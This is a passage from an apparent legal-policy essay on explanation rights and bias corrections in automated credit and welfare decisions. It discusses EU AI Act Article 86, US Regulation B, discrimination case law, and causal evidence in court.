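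A cut-off that decided the case is plausibly a main element of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, which would favour including the cut-off. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect alongside the equivalent right in the GDPR. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use may be for systems like Smart Check, in which people take the final decision. Even there, someone would have to show that being selected for investigation affected them significantly enough to qualify.

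The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems on the list to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's current text shows (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

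Few people may be able to use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so an operator could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts the systems in use today, regardless of when Article 86 takes effect. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since it seems to have been written to spare companies the cost of redesigning old products, and an explanation doesn't require a redesign. Public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030 in any case.

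If a bank adds a correction to an old model in 2028, it could bring the whole system under the Act if the correction counts as a significant change in design. Changing one cut-off probably would not count, but adding a learned correction like FRAPPÉ might.

### The reasons that American lenders owe

American law gives people who are refused credit a narrower but much more established right. As Franks and Miroshnikov note, lenders must tell applicants which factors led to an adverse decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just say that an applicant fell short of the qualifying score or its internal standards.

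The official commentary on the regulation adds two rules that matter for corrections. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender must give every principal reason. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Under these rules, the bus driver who lost his loan because of the correction at the nurse's lender would get a letter citing his debts. The law doesn't seem to require the letter to mention the correction. The nurse would get no statement of reasons, because the lender approved her. The American duty to give reasons therefore applies to the output, and covers a correction only when the correction is a principal reason for the refusal.

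Under a group cut-off, one could fairly say that the sex of the man who scored 58 was a principal reason for his refusal, since a woman with the same score would have got the loan. If the bank says so in its letter, it admits to something the same statute forbids, but if it leaves this reason out, the letter is arguably incomplete.

### When a clear explanation exposes the operator

Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination in Europe, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A good motive is generally not a defence. A group cut-off uses the attribute openly, which makes it the easiest correction both to explain and to challenge.

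The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbade employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the 1980s, government employment offices had commonly ranked job seekers' aptitude test scores within their own racial group, so that a Black applicant's percentile depended only on the scores of other Black applicants. This was in effect a post-hoc correction.

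Franks and Miroshnikov write that lenders cannot use protected attributes in credit decisions. The law has made an exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which can serve a disadvantaged group under a written plan. But in November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop commercial lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme.

The legal pressure to correct models has also weakened. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American agencies long treated a neutral rule as potentially unlawful if it harmed a protected group without sufficient business need. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give this doctrine low priority, and the bureau's November proposal would remove it from the credit regulation. A lender that announces a group cut-off therefore takes a clear legal risk to fix a problem that federal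 regulators are now less inclined to pursue. State law and private lawsuits can still give lenders a reason to correct their models.

European law gives operators more freedom to make such corrections, though less than they might assume. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice ruled that an employer could not automatically give women priority over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer also considered whether there were reasons specific to the individual man to choose him instead. Both cases concerned public employment, and EU countries may allow measures that compensate for disadvantages in access to services. But a fixed cut-off of 55 for women and 60 for men looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* than the one in *Marschall*, because nobody considers the individual man.

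The GDPR gives special protection to data on race, religion and health. It bars solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or there are reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases. The European Union's 2026 regulation allows more organisations to process these data to detect and correct bias, if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

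The rule suits a correction like FRAPPÉ, which uses the protected attribute only in training. It works poorly for group cut-offs, because the bias returns as soon as the operator stops using the attribute. It also does not cover sex, which is not specially protected data, so the hypothetical bank would have to look to discrimination law instead.

#### Does using the attribute only in the design avoid the problem?

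Operators have an incentive to use the protected attribute when designing a system rather than when deciding individual cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. But the court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender that chooses a fairer scoring rule before anyone applies is in a stronger legal position than one that changes the results of known applicants.

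The analogy to *Ricci* is limited. That case was about employment, and a lender that searches thousands of possible rules for the one that most helps a particular group is acting more deliberately than an employer rewriting an exam. The substitute inputs may also cause legal problems. On census data, FRAPPÉ's correction closely followed marital status, which American credit law also protects, so a lender using it would be replacing one forbidden reason with another.

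This shift makes decisions harder to explain. A correction that spreads its effect over many permitted inputs is legally safer partly because no single applicant can see what it did to them. Under the law, operators are thus expected to give clear reasons but also have grounds to avoid the corrections whose reasons are clearest. A correction can be both clear and legally safer, as when the nurse's lender cancelled the contribution of job tenure for everyone, which is easy to understand and makes no reference to sex. But that worked because most of the invented gap came from one input.

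### Causal evidence in court

To prove discrimination, a claimant usually has to show that a protected attribute caused the unfavourable decision. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, connect causal methods from computer science to the "but-for" test, which courts use to decide whether the harm would have happened without the alleged cause. For a corrected model, the answer depends on which cause the court hypothetically removes.

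| | If his sex had been different | If there had been no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 58 at the invented bank | Approved | Refused |
| Bus driver at the nurse's lender | Refused | Approved |

The bank lowered the cut-off for women and left the men's at 60, so the first man would have been refused even without the correction. He still has a stronger claim than the bus driver, because he would have been approved as a woman. The driver was refused because of the correction, but a woman with his record would have been refused too, so he could argue only that the lender chose the rule because of its effect on the sexes. An output explanation supports the first man's claim if it mentions the cut-offs. The driver would need a correction explanation even to learn that he had grounds for complaint.

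Binkyte and colleagues observe that courts sometimes also ask whether a human would have reached the same result without the AI system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged a sentence that followed a COMPAS risk assessment, partly because the tool took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that the judge would have imposed it anyway. An operator with human reviewers, as Amsterdam had, could use the same defence if someone challenged a biased flag or a badly chosen correction.

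Claimants also struggle to get the evidence. Binkyte and colleagues say that courts have relied on experts' general opinion of a system because analysing the system was impractical. They cite *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software, in which a full review of the code would have taken an estimated eight and a half years. The case is weaker support than they suggest, because the dispute was about the software's reliability, not discrimination, and the appeal court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code.

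They propose instead that experts agree on a causal graph and decide which paths from group to outcome an employer or lender can justify. They acknowledge that experts may disagree and that small changes to a graph can change the conclusion, as in the earlier census example. In court, each side would hire its own experts.

A draft EU directive on AI liability would have let claimants request some evidence about high-risk systems. Binkyte and colleagues point out that it mainly concerned whether a company had followed the AI Act's technical rules, which would not have revealed why the system refused a particular person. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That month, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that a credit agency may have to show its disputed methods to a judge. A refused applicant who suspects a hidden correction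 may therefore learn more by requesting her data than by suing for discrimination, if the decision was automated enough for the GDPR to apply.
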